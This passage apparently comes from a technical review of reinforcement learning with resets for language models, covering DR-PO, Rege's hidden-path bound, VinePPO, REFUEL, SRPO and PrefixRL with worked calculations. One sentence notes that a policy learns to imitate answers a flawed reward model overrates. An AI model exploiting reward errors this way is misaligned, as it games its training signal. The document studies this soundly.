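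Resets matter most for the value estimates. Since every rollout starts from a dataset prefix, the estimates are accurate on average over those prefixes. If the target policy's prefixes are reasonably common in the dataset, the estimates must be fairly accurate on them too, and √C_ST measures how much accuracy they can lose. Rollouts from the prompt would instead make the estimates accurate on the prefixes that the current policy generates, which might not include the ones the target policy uses.

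Optimisation error depends on coverage much more weakly. If the target policy gives some answer a million times the SFT policy's probability, the square root of the ratio is 1,000 but its natural logarithm is only about 14. Running more updates with a smaller KL penalty reduces optimisation error, but lets the policy move further from the SFT policy, which increases C_SFT and magnifies any mistakes in the reward model.

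Chang and colleagues conclude that the amount of data needed grows as 1/ε², where ε is the permitted gap, but they treat C_SFT as fixed. Their settings allow a KL divergence that grows as 1/ε³, so C_SFT can rise steeply as ε shrinks, and the number of human comparisons needed could be much larger.

The target can be any policy whose answers the SFT policy could plausibly write, not only the best policy, because the proof's dataset holds only the SFT policy's samples. If the SFT policy never writes a proof by contradiction, C_TR is infinite for every target policy that does, and the guarantee doesn't cover those policies. The update used to prove the guarantee also cannot discover such answers, because it only rescales probabilities that are already above zero, as the closed-form optimum does.

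For text, measuring coverage by prefixes is as strict as measuring it by complete answers. At the last token, the prefix and next token together form the complete answer, so C_ST equals C_TR.

The theorem is an upper bound on DR-PO's error. It doesn't show that PPO would do worse on the same problem, so it can't by itself explain DR-PO's higher win rate on summaries. Proving that resets are necessary would require a problem on which every method without them fails.

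### A hidden path of 20 tokens

Rege (2026), in *The Role of Generator Access in Autoregressive Post-Training*, constructs such a problem. The model has a small vocabulary, and one sequence of tokens is the hidden path. As long as the text follows the path, the model gives the correct next token a higher probability than the others. After one wrong token, all tokens are equally likely for the rest of the answer, so the probabilities no longer help identify the path.

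Suppose the vocabulary has 10 tokens, and the model gives the correct next token a probability of 0.5 and each of the other nine about 0.056. The correct path is 20 tokens long. Two versions of the model whose paths differ only in the last token behave identically except after the first 19 correct tokens. A learner can tell them apart only if a rollout produces those 19 tokens, which a rollout from the prompt does with probability 0.5¹⁹, or 1 in 524,288. To identify the right model at least two-thirds of the time, whichever one it is, the learner needs at least a one-third chance of producing those 19 tokens across all its rollouts. That takes at least 524,288/3 rollouts, or about 175,000.

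A learner that can return to its own prefixes needs far fewer samples. It samples the first token many times and keeps the most frequent one. It then returns to that one-token prefix, samples the second token many times, and continues in the same way to the end. Rege's formula for the number of samples at each step is

m = (2/Δ²) · ln(H(K − 1)/δ), rounded up

where K is the vocabulary size, δ is the permitted chance of failure, and Δ is the gap between the correct token's probability and any other's. Here Δ is 4/9, so 2/Δ² is 10.125. With δ at 5%, the logarithm is ln(20 × 9/0.05) = ln 3,600, or about 8.19. The product rounds up to 83 samples per step, and 20 steps take 1,660. Out of 83 samples, the correct token should appear about 41 times and each wrong one about 5 times, so the learner will rarely confuse them.

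The advantage grows quickly with length:

| Path length | Rollouts from the prompt, at least | Next-token samples with resets |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 171 | 760 |
| 20 | 174,763 | 1,660 |
| 40 | about 183 billion | 3,600 |

The two columns use different units, since a rollout generates a whole answer and a sample generates one token. At length 20, the rollouts come to about 3.5 million tokens, about 2,100 times the reset learner's total. The rollouts' task is also easier, since it only requires distinguishing two known candidates two-thirds of the time, while the reset learner recovers the entire path with 95% probability.

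Seeing the model's probabilities does not help a learner that must start every rollout from the prompt. Suppose each rollout came with the full next-token distribution at every prefix it visited. The learner could read the first correct token from a single rollout. To read the 11th, it would need a rollout that got the first ten right, which happens about once in 1,024 attempts, and reading the 20th would take about 524,288 attempts on average. Even a learner that knows the first 19 tokens cannot start its next rollout from them. Rege proves that this limit applies to every kind of information about a sampled answer, because such information can only summarize the answer and the distributions along it.

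This limit does not apply if the learner can choose which text to score. It could then request the exact probability of each of the ten possible tokens at every step, compare them, and recover the path with 200 queries. An interface that reports log-probabilities only for text the model has just sampled is therefore much weaker than an open model, which can score any text.

Greedy decoding, which always picks the model's most likely next token, would also produce the hidden path on its first attempt. Rege's definition of a rollout excludes it because each rollout must be a random sample from the model. In the paper's second construction, the most likely token is the same everywhere, and the useful information is in the less likely tokens. Greedy decoding then gives no useful information, even from a chosen prefix, but repeated sampling from that prefix still works. Rege does not prove that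 this second puzzle is exponentially hard for rollouts from the prompt, so no single example is shown to be hard for both greedy decoding and sampling from the prompt.

### When the learner already knows the opening

Another of Rege's constructions is closer to RLHF, with a reward and a KL penalty. One prompt has a single rewarded answer, made up of a known opening, a hidden middle and one of two possible last tokens. The base model slightly favours the correct tokens throughout the opening and the middle, but its probabilities don't indicate which last token is correct. The reward is large enough that the optimal policy, even with the KL penalty, writes the correct answer about 80% of the time.

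With an opening of 20 tokens, a middle of 5, and the same vocabulary and probabilities as before, a learner with resets can go straight through the opening and apply the step-by-step method to the middle. It needs at most 371 queries to the model and one to the reward, and finds the exact optimal policy with 95% probability. A learner without resets has at most a 10% chance of getting close to the optimum on the hardest version of the problem, even with 100,000 rollouts from the base model and 1,000 reward queries. The opening is known in both cases, but without resets the learner cannot make the base model continue from it.

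In real policy optimisation, training changes the model that writes the rollouts, so the policy could get better at the opening and reach the middle more often. This setting restricts that option because the reward is zero for anything except the complete answer, so training has nothing to reinforce until a rollout finds that answer by chance. Also rewarding a correct opening would change the problem considerably.

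### The base model's coverage as a limit

The hidden path is hard to find because the model rarely writes it. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025) studies how far this difficulty is unavoidable. Its coverage coefficient is the largest ratio between an answer's probability under the optimal KL-regularised policy and its probability under the base model. In the two-answer example from the start of the report, where the better answer's probability rose from 0.1 to 0.45, the coefficient is about 4.5. It can never exceed exp(R/β), where R is the range of rewards, which is about 22,000 when R = 1 and β = 0.1.

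Foster and colleagues consider policies that multiply the base model's probabilities by the exponential of a linear score, which roughly corresponds to training only a network's last layer. The learner can sample complete answers from any such policy but doesn't see their log-probabilities. In the hardest problems of this kind, the base model rarely produces the one answer that earns a high reward. Foster and colleagues prove that the learner must either request rewards for a substantial fraction of all possible answers or draw a number of samples that grows with the coverage coefficient, up to a limit close to exp(1/(2β)) when the score has enough features.

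When the base model has poor coverage, an algorithm must draw more samples, but it can need far fewer rewards than samples. The SpannerSampling algorithm draws many pairs of answers from the base model and requests rewards only when a pair differs in a way it has not yet examined. It then fits a reward model and uses it to accept or reject further samples from the base model. Poor coverage does not increase the number of rewards it needs, which is valuable when each reward requires a person's judgement. The finished policy also has to search whenever it answers, drawing a number of samples roughly proportional to the coverage coefficient.

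Foster and colleagues also prove, under a standard assumption about how hard certain logic problems are, that a method exploring only with policies of the trained form cannot use both rewards and computing time efficiently. Changing the training loss alone therefore doesn't remove the obstacle. Their positive result depends on filtering samples in a way that no single policy of that form reproduces.

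An algorithm that can return to earlier prefixes can rely on the base model's coverage of individual tokens instead of whole answers. If a good policy gives each correct token twice the base model's probability, the token-level coverage coefficient is 2, but the answer-level coefficient over 20 tokens is 2²⁰, or about a million. A policy that always writes Rege's hidden path has exactly these ratios. Foster and colleagues' second algorithm uses resets to work backwards from the last token to the first, collecting informative prefixes as it goes. The number of samples it needs is polynomial in the token-level coefficient, the answer length and the other quantities in the problem.

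The result needs the extra condition that the optimal policy can also be written one token at a time using the available linear features. A simple reward does not guarantee this, because the best next token depends on the rewards of all possible continuations, and a linear score of the current prefix may be unable to summarise them. Foster and colleagues describe the result as a proof of concept, with much worse dependence on the other quantities than SpannerSampling has.

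Some experimental evidence suggests that initial probability matters. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) trained models to produce a target quotation, using a sparse reward. Qwen2-7B, which started at a success rate of about 3.5%, showed no progress for 40 steps and then learned the behaviour. Qwen3-1.7B started at about 0.5% and never learned it. The two models also differ in size and training, so the starting rate may not be the only cause.

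The paper's test on a single competition mathematics problem is a better comparison because it uses versions of one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Sparse rewards raised one version's success rate from 26.6% to 85.9%, but another's only from 3.92% to 10.2%. A version with no successes in 128 attempts stayed at zero. Denser feedback raised the 3.92% version to 92.2%, so low coverage did not prevent learning in that case, but the denser feedback did not help the version that started at zero.

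These worst-case results can make ordinary tasks look harder than they are, because the hidden path has one correct answer, while a mathematics problem may have thousands of acceptable solutions. If 1,000 answers were correct, each with a probability of one in a million, sampling would find one about once in 1,000 attempts. *The Coverage Principle* (2025) notes that Best-of-N needs good coverage, but that when only the final answer counts, it is enough for the model to give that answer a reasonable total probability across all lines of reasoning. A summary has even more acceptable versions, and sampling from the prompt may already reach many of them.

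### Finding prefixes worth returning to

The hidden path is also unusually easy for a learner with resets to find, because the most frequent next token is always the correct one. In most problems, the learner has to discover which prefixes are worth revisiting. *The Power of Resets in Online Reinforcement Learning* (Mhammedi, Foster and Rakhlin, 2024) calls this a chicken-and-egg problem, because the learner must explore to find informative states but can't explore efficiently without knowing which states are informative.

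Local simulator access lets a learner restart during training from any state it has already encountered, but the finished policy must work without restarts. Go-Explore, an algorithm that used this kind of access, achieved the best results on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game where rewards are rare and an agent has to explore systematically.

Mhammedi and colleagues prove that a learner that can reset can rely on weaker assumptions about its value function. When an action has random outcomes, trying it once gives a noisy estimate of what follows, and that noise biases the usual test of whether a value function is consistent. With resets, the learner can repeat the action from the same state and average the results. It then only needs a class of functions that contains the true optimal values, whereas earlier methods without resets needed a much richer class.

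This advantage carries over poorly to plain text generation, because appending a token involves no randomness to average out. It could matter for an agent that calls unreliable tools, if a reset can restore the tools' state as well as the text.

The guarantee also requires coverability, meaning that one distribution over states and actions can cover everything that any policy might do. Unrestricted text falls far short of this. With a vocabulary of 10 tokens and answers 20 tokens long, there are 10²⁰ possible sequences, and for each one there is a policy that always writes it, so a distribution that covers them all must be spread over 10²⁰ possibilities. A language model avoids searching that whole space only because its training has already made most sequences very unlikely.

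In practice, DR-PO takes its prefixes from human answers, and PrefixRL takes them from partial solutions. *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* analyses an ideal oracle that identifies states with room for improvement, and approximates it by prompting the model to locate its own mistakes. None of these sources is guaranteed to supply the prefix a problem needs.

The reward must also be accurate on the answers that resets reach. Rege's hidden-path reward is exact, and Foster and colleagues assume that reward queries are correct on average. A learned reward model is not guaranteed to be either. In DR-PO's bound, ten times as many rollouts per update would cut the error in the value estimates by a factor of about 3.2 but leave the reward-model error unchanged. Chang and colleagues point out that a reward model trained only on comparisons of poor answers may fail to give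 a good one a high score. A human opening followed by the policy's continuation can be unlike anything in those comparisons. If the reward model overrates such an answer, the policy learns to write more like it.

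## Branching from the model's own attempts to locate the step that mattered

Training already produces attempts by the policy, and their prefixes can serve as reset points. Resetting to one does little for coverage, because the policy could already reach it on its own. These resets are more useful for credit assignment, which means working out which part of a long answer led to the final reward. A forty-line solution that ends in the wrong number may contain a single bad line, but GRPO gives all forty lines the same negative advantage. Restarting from different points along the solution can show where it went wrong.

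### Measuring a step by finishing the answer several times

The most direct way to estimate a prefix's value is to have the policy continue from it several times and average the rewards. Suppose the policy continues eight times from just before a certain step, and two of the eight solutions are correct. The estimated value there is 0.25. If six of eight solutions are correct when it continues from just after the step, the estimated value there is 0.75. The step's estimated advantage is the difference, 0.5.

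With eight continuations, the standard error of the difference is about 0.22, so the true advantage could easily be 0.3 or 0.7. Halving the error takes four times as many continuations.

*VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) replaces PPO's value network with estimates of this kind and leaves the rest of the algorithm unchanged. It splits each training answer into steps, mostly at line breaks and punctuation, and has the current policy finish the answer nine times from the start of each step. Every token in a step receives that step's advantage. The policy trains on the original answers, and the extra continuations are used only to estimate values.

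In one example, the model has to find g(4), given f(x) = 2x − 3 and g(f(x)) = 5 − 4x. The correct method is to solve f(x) = 4, which gives x = 3.5 and g(4) = −9. In its second step, the model set out to find f(4) instead, and that step had an estimated advantage of −0.6. The later steps carried the mistake through to an answer of −15, but their advantages were zero because the solution was already lost. In another example, two routine steps in adding a fraction had advantages of −0.3 and 0.4, which may partly be noise, since neither step contained an error or an insight.

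### What VinePPO's extra sampling bought

If an answer has ten steps of equal length, nine continuations from each of the ten starting points add up to about 50 answers' worth of text. The measured slowdown was much smaller, since inference software generates many continuations in parallel and generation is only part of a training step. Kazemnejad and colleagues trained two models on MATH, a set of competition problems, and timed PPO and VinePPO on the same hardware:

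| Model | PPO, seconds per step | VinePPO, seconds per step | Steps to match PPO's best accuracy | Time to match it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RhoMath 1.1B | 80 | 380 | 9 times fewer | 3.0 times less |
| DeepSeekMath 7B | 312 | 583 | 2.8 times fewer | 1.51 times less |

The figures for the 7B model are consistent. For the 1.1B model, taking nine times fewer steps, each 4.75 times as long, would cut the time by a factor of only 1.9. For the reported saving to hold, the early steps must have run faster than average. VinePPO also saves memory because it doesn't need a value network, which takes 112 GB during training for a 7B model.

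VinePPO had the highest test accuracy of all the methods on both MATH and GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, with a wider lead on MATH. It used the settings that worked best for PPO, so tuning does not explain the lead. It also beat GRPO, which trained on the same number of answers but didn't use compute on extra continuations. The timings cover only PPO and VinePPO. GRPO would be harder to beat on time than PPO because, like VinePPO, it doesn't train a value network.

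The learned value network was poor at ranking individual steps. Kazemnejad and colleagues took five possible next steps from the same prefix, measured each step's true value with 256 continuations, and checked whether the network scored the best one highest. For most of training, it did little better than chance. The network still explained 70% to 90% of the variance in values overall, which would normally count as a good result. A network can achieve that by distinguishing easy problems from hard ones, even if it can't identify the better steps within a problem.

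On a second test, the network's estimates came within 0.05 of the true value up to 65% of the time, and VinePPO's did so 70% to 90% of the time. VinePPO's nine continuations can only produce multiples of one-ninth, so when the true value is 0.5, the nearest possible estimates miss by 0.056 and count as wrong. VinePPO could score so well only because many prefixes were almost certain to succeed or almost certain to fail. Most steps therefore changed the chance of success very little, and the policy's success on a problem often depended on one or two of them.

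Reducing the number of continuations from nine to three or one lowered accuracy on the 1.1B model. It also made training slower overall, even though each step took less time, because the noisier advantages made the updates less effective.

### Sharing continuations in a tree

VinePPO discards its continuations after counting how many succeed, while a tree makes further use of them. Suppose the policy writes four openings, continues each in four ways, and finishes each of those in four ways. The tree has 64 complete answers but only 84 segments, whereas 64 separate answers of three segments each would need 192. Each segment has three alternatives that start from the same text, so the program can compare them directly.

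*TSBPO* (2026), a method for agents that act over several turns, scores each branch by averaging the rewards of all the finished attempts below it and subtracting a penalty for any invalid actions along the branch. A branch's advantage is its score minus the average score of the branches that split off at the same point. If two branches without penalties lead to success rates of 75% and 25%, their advantages are 0.25 and −0.25. Sharing text between attempts reduces how much the model has to generate, but it makes the estimates less precise, because finished attempts that share most of their text tend to succeed or fail together. In the four-way tree, 16 answers contribute to the value of each opening, but they contain only four different second segments.

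In *Segment Policy Optimization*, Guo, Xu and colleagues (2025) developed a tree version and a chain version of their method. The chain version restarts from points along a single answer, as VinePPO does. Their segments need not be complete sentences or lines. They reasoned that the value is more likely to change where the policy was unsure what to write, so the chain version ends a segment after a fixed number of low-probability tokens. An optional mask limits the update to those tokens.

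The chain version was 6 to 12 percentage points more accurate than PPO and GRPO on GSM8K. The tree version, intended for longer reasoning, beat GRPO by 7 to 11 points on 500 MATH problems, with limits of about 2,000 and 4,000 tokens. Under such tight limits, a model can gain accuracy just by reaching its answer sooner, so better reasoning may not account for the whole difference. Guo and colleagues present the tree mainly as a way to reduce the computation spent on sampling, since restarting from every boundary of a long answer would require too much.

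Another way to reduce sampling is to measure fewer steps. In *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a judge model picks out a stretch of an agent's attempt that looks decisive, and the policy generates continuations from the start and end of that stretch. Tokens in the stretch receive a bonus on top of their GRPO advantage, whose size depends on the outcomes of those continuations. The judge's choice alone adds no bonus, so a bad choice mostly wastes some sampling.

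### Comparing two endings of a conversation

All of these methods count successes, which requires a reliable way to check the final answer. A conversation has no correct final answer, but a reward model can score it as a whole. *Regressing the Relative Future* (Gao, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) uses resets to work out how much each of the assistant's replies contributed to that score. Its method, REFUEL, treats each whole reply as one action and the conversation so far as the prefix.

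Common practice is to train only the last reply in conversations from a dataset, where the earlier replies come from some other model. When people use the trained assistant, it has to continue from its own earlier replies, which may be quite different. REFUEL instead has the current policy talk with a simulated user, picks one of the policy's turns at random, and resets to that point. The policy then writes a second reply and continues to the end, which produces two complete conversations with the same beginning.

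The update starts from the same closed form as the KL-regularised optimum. If the new policy should equal the old one times exp(ηQ), divided by a normalising constant, then the logarithm of the new-to-old probability ratio is ηQ minus the log of that constant. Subtracting this expression for one reply from the same expression for another reply to the same prefix removes the constant, which nobody could compute. REFUEL then fits the policy by least squares so that

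(1/η) · [log(π(y|s)/πₜ(y|s)) − log(π(y′|s)/πₜ(y′|s))] ≈ r − r′

where s is the shared prefix, y and y′ are the two replies, πₜ is the current policy, and r and r′ are the scores of the two complete conversations. The coefficient η sets how far each update goes. If the conversations score 2.0 and 1.0, η is 0.5 and the current policy finds both replies equally likely, the target is a new policy that writes the first reply about 1.65 times as often as the second.

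The difference in scores from a single pair is noisy because the later turns might have gone better or worse for unrelated reasons. But on average it equals the difference in Q-values, and least squares fits the average. REFUEL therefore needs only two continuations per prefix and no value network. Gao and colleagues prove that it can match any policy whose conversations and replies the training data covers, but they do not expect it to match the best possible policy, since it does not explore strategically.

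Their main experiment started from Llama-3-8B-it, with Llama-3.1-70B-it playing the user in conversations of up to five turns. GPT-4 compared each model's replies with those of the untrained 8B model on 500 test prompts. REBEL, the single-turn method that REFUEL extends, uses the same regression, so its variants separate the effects of two choices:

| Model | Earlier turns from | Turns trained | Win rate, turn 1 | Win rate, turn 5 | Average |
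|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REBEL | Dataset | Last only | 60.0% | 48.4% | 51.5% |
| REBEL | Own policy | Last only | 55.2% | 57.8% | 54.2% |
| REBEL | Dataset | Any | 58.3% | 54.6% | 54.2% |
| REFUEL | Own policy | Any | 55.2% | 58.6% | 56.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B-it | – | – | 70.4% | 55.4% | 61.2% |

Using the policy's own conversations and training on any turn instead of only the last each added about 2.5 points on average. Both gains are only slightly larger than the sampling error in a single win rate, which is roughly 2.2 points. The method in the third row also uses resets, but to prefixes from a dataset. DR-PO gained a lot from dataset prefixes in summarisation, but in a dialogue such a prefix contains several replies that the policy might never have given, and the user's reactions to them.

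Gao and colleagues emphasise that their 8B model outperformed the 70B model in long conversations. It led by 4.2 points at turn 4 and 3.2 at turn 5, which is not much more than sampling error could produce. The 70B model led by about 15 points at turn 1 and 13 at turn 2, and did better on average.

A second experiment took the user's questions from existing datasets instead of simulating them. On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, GPT-4 preferred REFUEL to the starting model in 82.8% of comparisons, against 80.2% for REBEL trained on the last turn of its own conversations. On UltraInteract, a set of reasoning tasks, the figures were 79.6% and 73.4%, although REFUEL had also moved further from the starting model, by 93 nats compared with 63. REBEL trained on any turn, with prefixes from the dataset, won only 34.4% of comparisons on UltraInteract.

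Gao and colleagues did not run PPO, citing the memory its value network would need. They also didn't test the simplest version of plain policy optimisation, which would score a whole conversation and apply that score to every reply. Their results support training on the policy's own conversations, but don't show how much of REFUEL's gain depends on branching partway through them.

### Why the choice of branching point matters

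Measuring every step takes a lot of compute, and picking one at random often selects a step that made no difference. In *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning*, Samanta and colleagues at Meta ask how much it would help to know which steps matter. They call a state improvable if some action there has an advantage at or above a threshold τ. Their ideal oracle identifies whether a given state is improvable, and p is the fraction of states visited by the policy that are improvable.

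They add this oracle to conservative policy iteration, which otherwise samples from all visited states. Suppose a fraction p = 0.1 of those states can be improved, with an average available advantage of at least τ = 0.2, and nothing can be gained in the rest. Averaged over all visited states, the available advantage could then be as small as 0.02. The noise is about the same whether the algorithm samples from all states or only the improvable ones, and detecting a signal ten times smaller takes 100 times as many samples, so the oracle reduces the number of samples needed by a factor of 1/p².

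The oracle also allows a larger update, because the policy changes only in the improvable states, which disturbs less of its behaviour elsewhere. The guaranteed gain per update is τ²p²/(8HR) with random resets and τ²p/(16HR) with the oracle, where H is the number of steps and R is the largest reward per step. When p is 0.1, the guaranteed gain is five times larger with the oracle.

The saving is measured only in full rollouts. Finding one improvable state still takes 1/p queries to the oracle on average, or ten in this example, so each query has to take little compute. The theorem also covers only a single update and assumes that the oracle is always right.

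### Random and self-located resets

RRPO and SRPO are practical versions of the two approaches. RRPO resets at random, while SRPO uses the model's own opinion of where it went wrong in place of the oracle. The model writes its reasoning as a series of separate steps, up to 20 per answer. For each prompt, the procedure is as follows:

1. Sample answers from the prompt until one is wrong, and set the wrong one aside.
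2. Keep any correct answers that came before it, and sample more until there are four.
3. Choose a step in the wrong answer. RRPO picks one at random, while SRPO asks the model for the first step that it cannot justify.
4. Go back to just before that step, and let the policy finish the answer four times.
5. Compute GRPO's advantages separately within each group of four.
6. Update the policy on all eight answers, leaving out the copied steps.

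The separate groups keep the comparison fair, since an answer that restarts from a poor prefix is judged only against others from the same prefix. Samanta and colleagues also tried using all eight rollouts for resets, from either one prefix or two, but an even split between fresh attempts and resets did best on most benchmarks.

They trained Qwen2.5-14B and OLMo-3-7B on 400 olympiad mathematics problems, using about eight rollouts per prompt for every method. They then tested the models on ten benchmarks in mathematics, science and commonsense reasoning. SRPO had the best score on seven of the ten with Qwen and six with OLMo. The table gives five of the Qwen results, as percentages with the spread over three seeds. SPO-Tree is the tree version of Segment Policy Optimization.

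| Method | Olympiads | StrategyQA | CommonsenseQA | Materials science | Physics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.0 | 71.4 | 65.8 | 30.0 | 26.6 |
| GRPO | 25.0 ± 1.5 | 69.5 ± 2.8 | 66.1 ± 16.7 | 29.4 ± 5.7 | 26.9 ± 6.8 |
| SPO-Tree | 25.1 ± 1.1 | 71.7 ± 1.2 | 66.7 ± 0.9 | 29.0 ± 0.2 | 24.5 ± 1.1 |
| RRPO | 25.7 ± 0.9 | 69.6 ± 3.9 | 77.7 ± 2.3 | 37.5 ± 2.9 | 39.8 ± 13.0 |
| SRPO | 25.5 ± 1.2 | 74.9 ± 0.2 | 80.6 ± 0.9 | 39.3 ± 2.6 | 45.5 ± 11.8 |

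None of these methods improved Qwen on olympiad problems, the kind it trained on. The large gains came on science and commonsense questions. Samanta and colleagues regard these gains as generalisation, but training on 400 mathematics problems is unlikely to have taught the model physics. Part of the improvement may come from something simpler, such as finishing answers properly in the step-by-step format.

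They describe RRPO as comparable to GRPO, which is fair on average, but the results differed greatly between the two models. With Qwen, RRPO was well ahead of GRPO on the last three benchmarks in the table and close behind SRPO, so much of the benefit there came from resetting itself rather than from choosing the reset point well. With OLMo, RRPO fell far behind GRPO on the same three benchmarks, scoring 56.9% against 72.3% on CommonsenseQA, with a spread of 25.7 points. SRPO beat both on all three, scoring 74.8% on CommonsenseQA. Choosing the reset point well seems to have mattered much more for OLMo, although three seeds are too few to be sure with a spread that wide.

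SPO-Tree did about as well as GRPO with Qwen, whereas Guo and colleagues found large gains. The training data, budget and models all differed, so this isn't a failed replication, but it suggests that the benefit of branching depends heavily on the set-up.

The coding experiment used 383 medium-difficulty problems from LiveCodeBench with OLMo-3-7B. SRPO matched the pass rates of GRPO and RRPO two to three times faster, and reached a higher final pass rate. Training and testing used the same problems with different unit tests, so the result shows how quickly the model learned those problems but is little evidence of how well it would do on new ones. SRPO generated only 8% more tokens than GRPO, but its training took about 1.5 times as long, because the second group of answers has to wait until the first is finished and the model has located the error. If the speed-up refers to training steps,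 SRPO would be closer to 1.3 to 2 times faster in elapsed time.

### How well the model finds its own mistakes

To check the reset points, Samanta and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.5 to find the first error in the same failed programs. About half of SRPO's reset points were at or before the step that Opus identified, which left a clean prefix. The other half were too late, so the policy continued from reasoning that already contained the mistake. At least one of the four continuations was correct for 28.7% of the clean prefixes, compared with 16.3% of the others.

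They conclude that better localisation would make resets more productive. That is plausible, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of localisation, because clean prefixes also tend to be shorter, and a shorter prefix gives the policy more room to try something different regardless of where the error is. Opus's choice is also only another model's estimate. Comparing clean and faulty prefixes of the same length would be a better test.

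Many of the resets taught the policy nothing because all four continuations in a group had the same outcome, which left no advantages to learn from. The share of such groups was 87.5% at the first training step, when the shared outcome was usually failure, and fell to 65.6% by the eleventh and last step as the policy became better at recovering from its mistakes.

RRPO and SRPO both need a check that marks an answer as wrong, and Samanta and colleagues leave rewards without such a check as an open direction. A reward model scores a summary or a piece of advice without a clear line between success and failure, and a mediocre answer may have no first error to return to. REFUEL avoids this problem because it needs only the difference between two scores, but it picks the turn to branch from at random. An RLHF method that also chose where to branch would need some other sign that a reply had gone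 wrong, such as a sharp fall in the expected score. Even a perfect choice of branching point may not help on very hard problems, because all the estimated values are zero if the policy fails from every prefix it can reach.

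## Training from partial solutions on problems the model almost never solves

Both GRPO and SRPO stall on very hard problems, because when every answer in a group fails, all the advantages are zero. Suppose a policy solves a problem once in 5,000 attempts. A group of eight answers contains a success about 0.16% of the time, and a group of 64 about 1.3% of the time, so nearly all the sampling is wasted even with large groups.

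In *Adaptive Guidance Accelerates Reinforcement Learning of Reasoning Models*, Nath, Lau and colleagues (2025) measured how much plain training depends on problems the model can already sometimes solve. They used GRPO to train five Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, then looked at the test problems each model newly solved. At every size, the untrained model could already solve most of these problems at least once in 16 attempts.

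A partial solution can help the policy solve a harder problem. If the policy succeeds on one in four attempts when it starts halfway through a correct answer, most groups will contain both successes and failures, so their advantages will no longer be zero.

### Moving the starting point backwards

An earlier version of this idea, the reverse curriculum, came from robotics and games. Xi, Chen and colleagues (2024) applied it to language models in *Training Large Language Models for Reasoning through Reverse Curriculum Reinforcement Learning*. They cut a correct solution at five or six points and trained the policy with PPO, starting from the last cut, where little of the solution remained. They then moved the start back one cut at a time until the policy was solving the whole problem.

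Suppose a solution has six steps, and at each step the policy chooses at random among four options, one of which is correct. Starting from the prompt, it succeeds once in 4,096 attempts on average. Starting from the last cut, with only the final step left, it needs about four attempts. Once it has learned that step, it needs about four more from the cut before. Working back to the prompt this way takes about 24 attempts in total, as long as the policy retains what it learned at the later cuts.

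In practice, accuracy dropped sharply whenever the starting point moved. Xi and colleagues suggest that the policy had overfitted to simple patterns from the early stages. Their final method, R³, trains from all the cuts at once instead of in a fixed order. The table shows Llama2-7B's accuracy on GSM8K word problems and its average accuracy over eight reasoning tasks.

| Training | GSM8K | Eight-task average |
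|---|---|---|
| SFT | 41.55% | 60.19% |
| RL from the prompt | 44.67% | 61.48% |
| Start moved back in stages | 47.69% | 62.81% |
| All starting points mixed (R³) | 50.49% | 65.62% |

Mixing the starting points helped more than ordering them. The most useful starting points were far from the end of the solution, and removing the easiest ones did little harm.

R³'s lead on GSM8K depends heavily on its settings. The 50.49% came from a KL coefficient of 0.05 and a reward of 0.2 for any wrong answer that was a number. With other values for either setting, Xi and colleagues measured between 44.1% and 46.6%, which is close to the baseline. The SFT model could also solve many of these problems already, so the experiment provides little evidence about problems that a model almost never solves.

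### How PrefixRL builds its training set

Researchers at Meta, Carnegie Mellon and the University of Southern California designed PrefixRL, the method in *Reuse your FLOPs*, for those problems. It works as follows:

1. Choose problems for which the base model's pass@512, the chance of at least one correct answer in 512 attempts, is close to zero.
2. Keep sampling answers from the base model until one is correct. This is called rejection sampling.
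3. Cut the correct answer at three random points, between 40% and 80% of the way through.
4. Train on the three prefixed problems together with the original, rewarding only a correct final answer and leaving the copied tokens out of the update.

The policy update resembles GRPO's, but it has no KL penalty and doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

Step 2 has to find a success on problems that plain training almost never solves, but PrefixRL can use a single success many times. With 128 problems per batch, eight rollouts each and 400 updates, a plain run over 1,000 problems makes about 410 attempts at each one. If one of those attempts succeeds, it contributes to only one update. PrefixRL uses more compute to find the success, but then trains from its prefixes throughout the run.

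Where the solution is cut matters because some parts are harder than others. On five sample problems, accuracy stayed near zero as the prefix grew longer, then jumped once the prefix included a key idea, such as the lemma the solution needed. Starting from such a prefix, the policy can practise carrying out the idea, but it still has to learn to come up with it.

### What the proofs establish

Training on prefixed problems could in principle draw the policy away from solving the original ones. *Reuse your FLOPs* proves that the two goals agree at the optimum. The proof assumes that every prefix comes from a correct answer and that the answers are realisable, meaning the network can represent a policy that would write exactly those answers.

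With one problem and three prefixes, the objective is the sum of four success rates. The assumed policy always succeeds on all four, so the maximum is 4, and any policy that reaches it must always solve the original problem. However, a policy that always succeeded from every prefix but never solved the original problem would score 3, and the theorem does not rule out training getting stuck there.

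A second result gives a worst case for plain policy optimisation, in which the reward is 1 for a single hidden string of binary digits and 0 for every other string. With 30 digits, a million rollouts from the prompt have about a 0.1% chance of finding the string. PrefixRL can learn the digits from last to first, and the number of samples it needs does not grow exponentially with the string's length.

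But in the proof, PrefixRL starts with the hidden string. Finding it by rejection sampling would take about a billion attempts, which would cancel PrefixRL's advantage. Rege's hidden-path example is stronger in this respect, because the learner with resets finds the path on its own.

The paper also gives an upper bound on PrefixRL's remaining error that doesn't grow with the length of the answer. This bound looks too optimistic, because the proof averages the policy's shortfalls across steps when it should add them up. A policy that makes a fatal mistake 1% of the time at each of 20 steps has an average shortfall of about 1% per step but fails on 18% of its answers. Correcting this would weaken the bound for long answers but would not remove the exponential gap.

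### Accuracy at equal compute

The main experiment used 1,000 competition problems and a Llama-3.1-8B model already fine-tuned on reasoning examples. The strongest baseline fine-tuned the model on the same correct answers that PrefixRL cuts into prefixes, then ran reinforcement learning from the prompt. PrefixRL reached the same training accuracy with about half the compute, even counting the compute used for rejection sampling. With equal compute, its accuracy on the original problems, without any prefix, was over 45 percentage points higher than the baseline's. With Qwen3-4B, the lead was 30 points.

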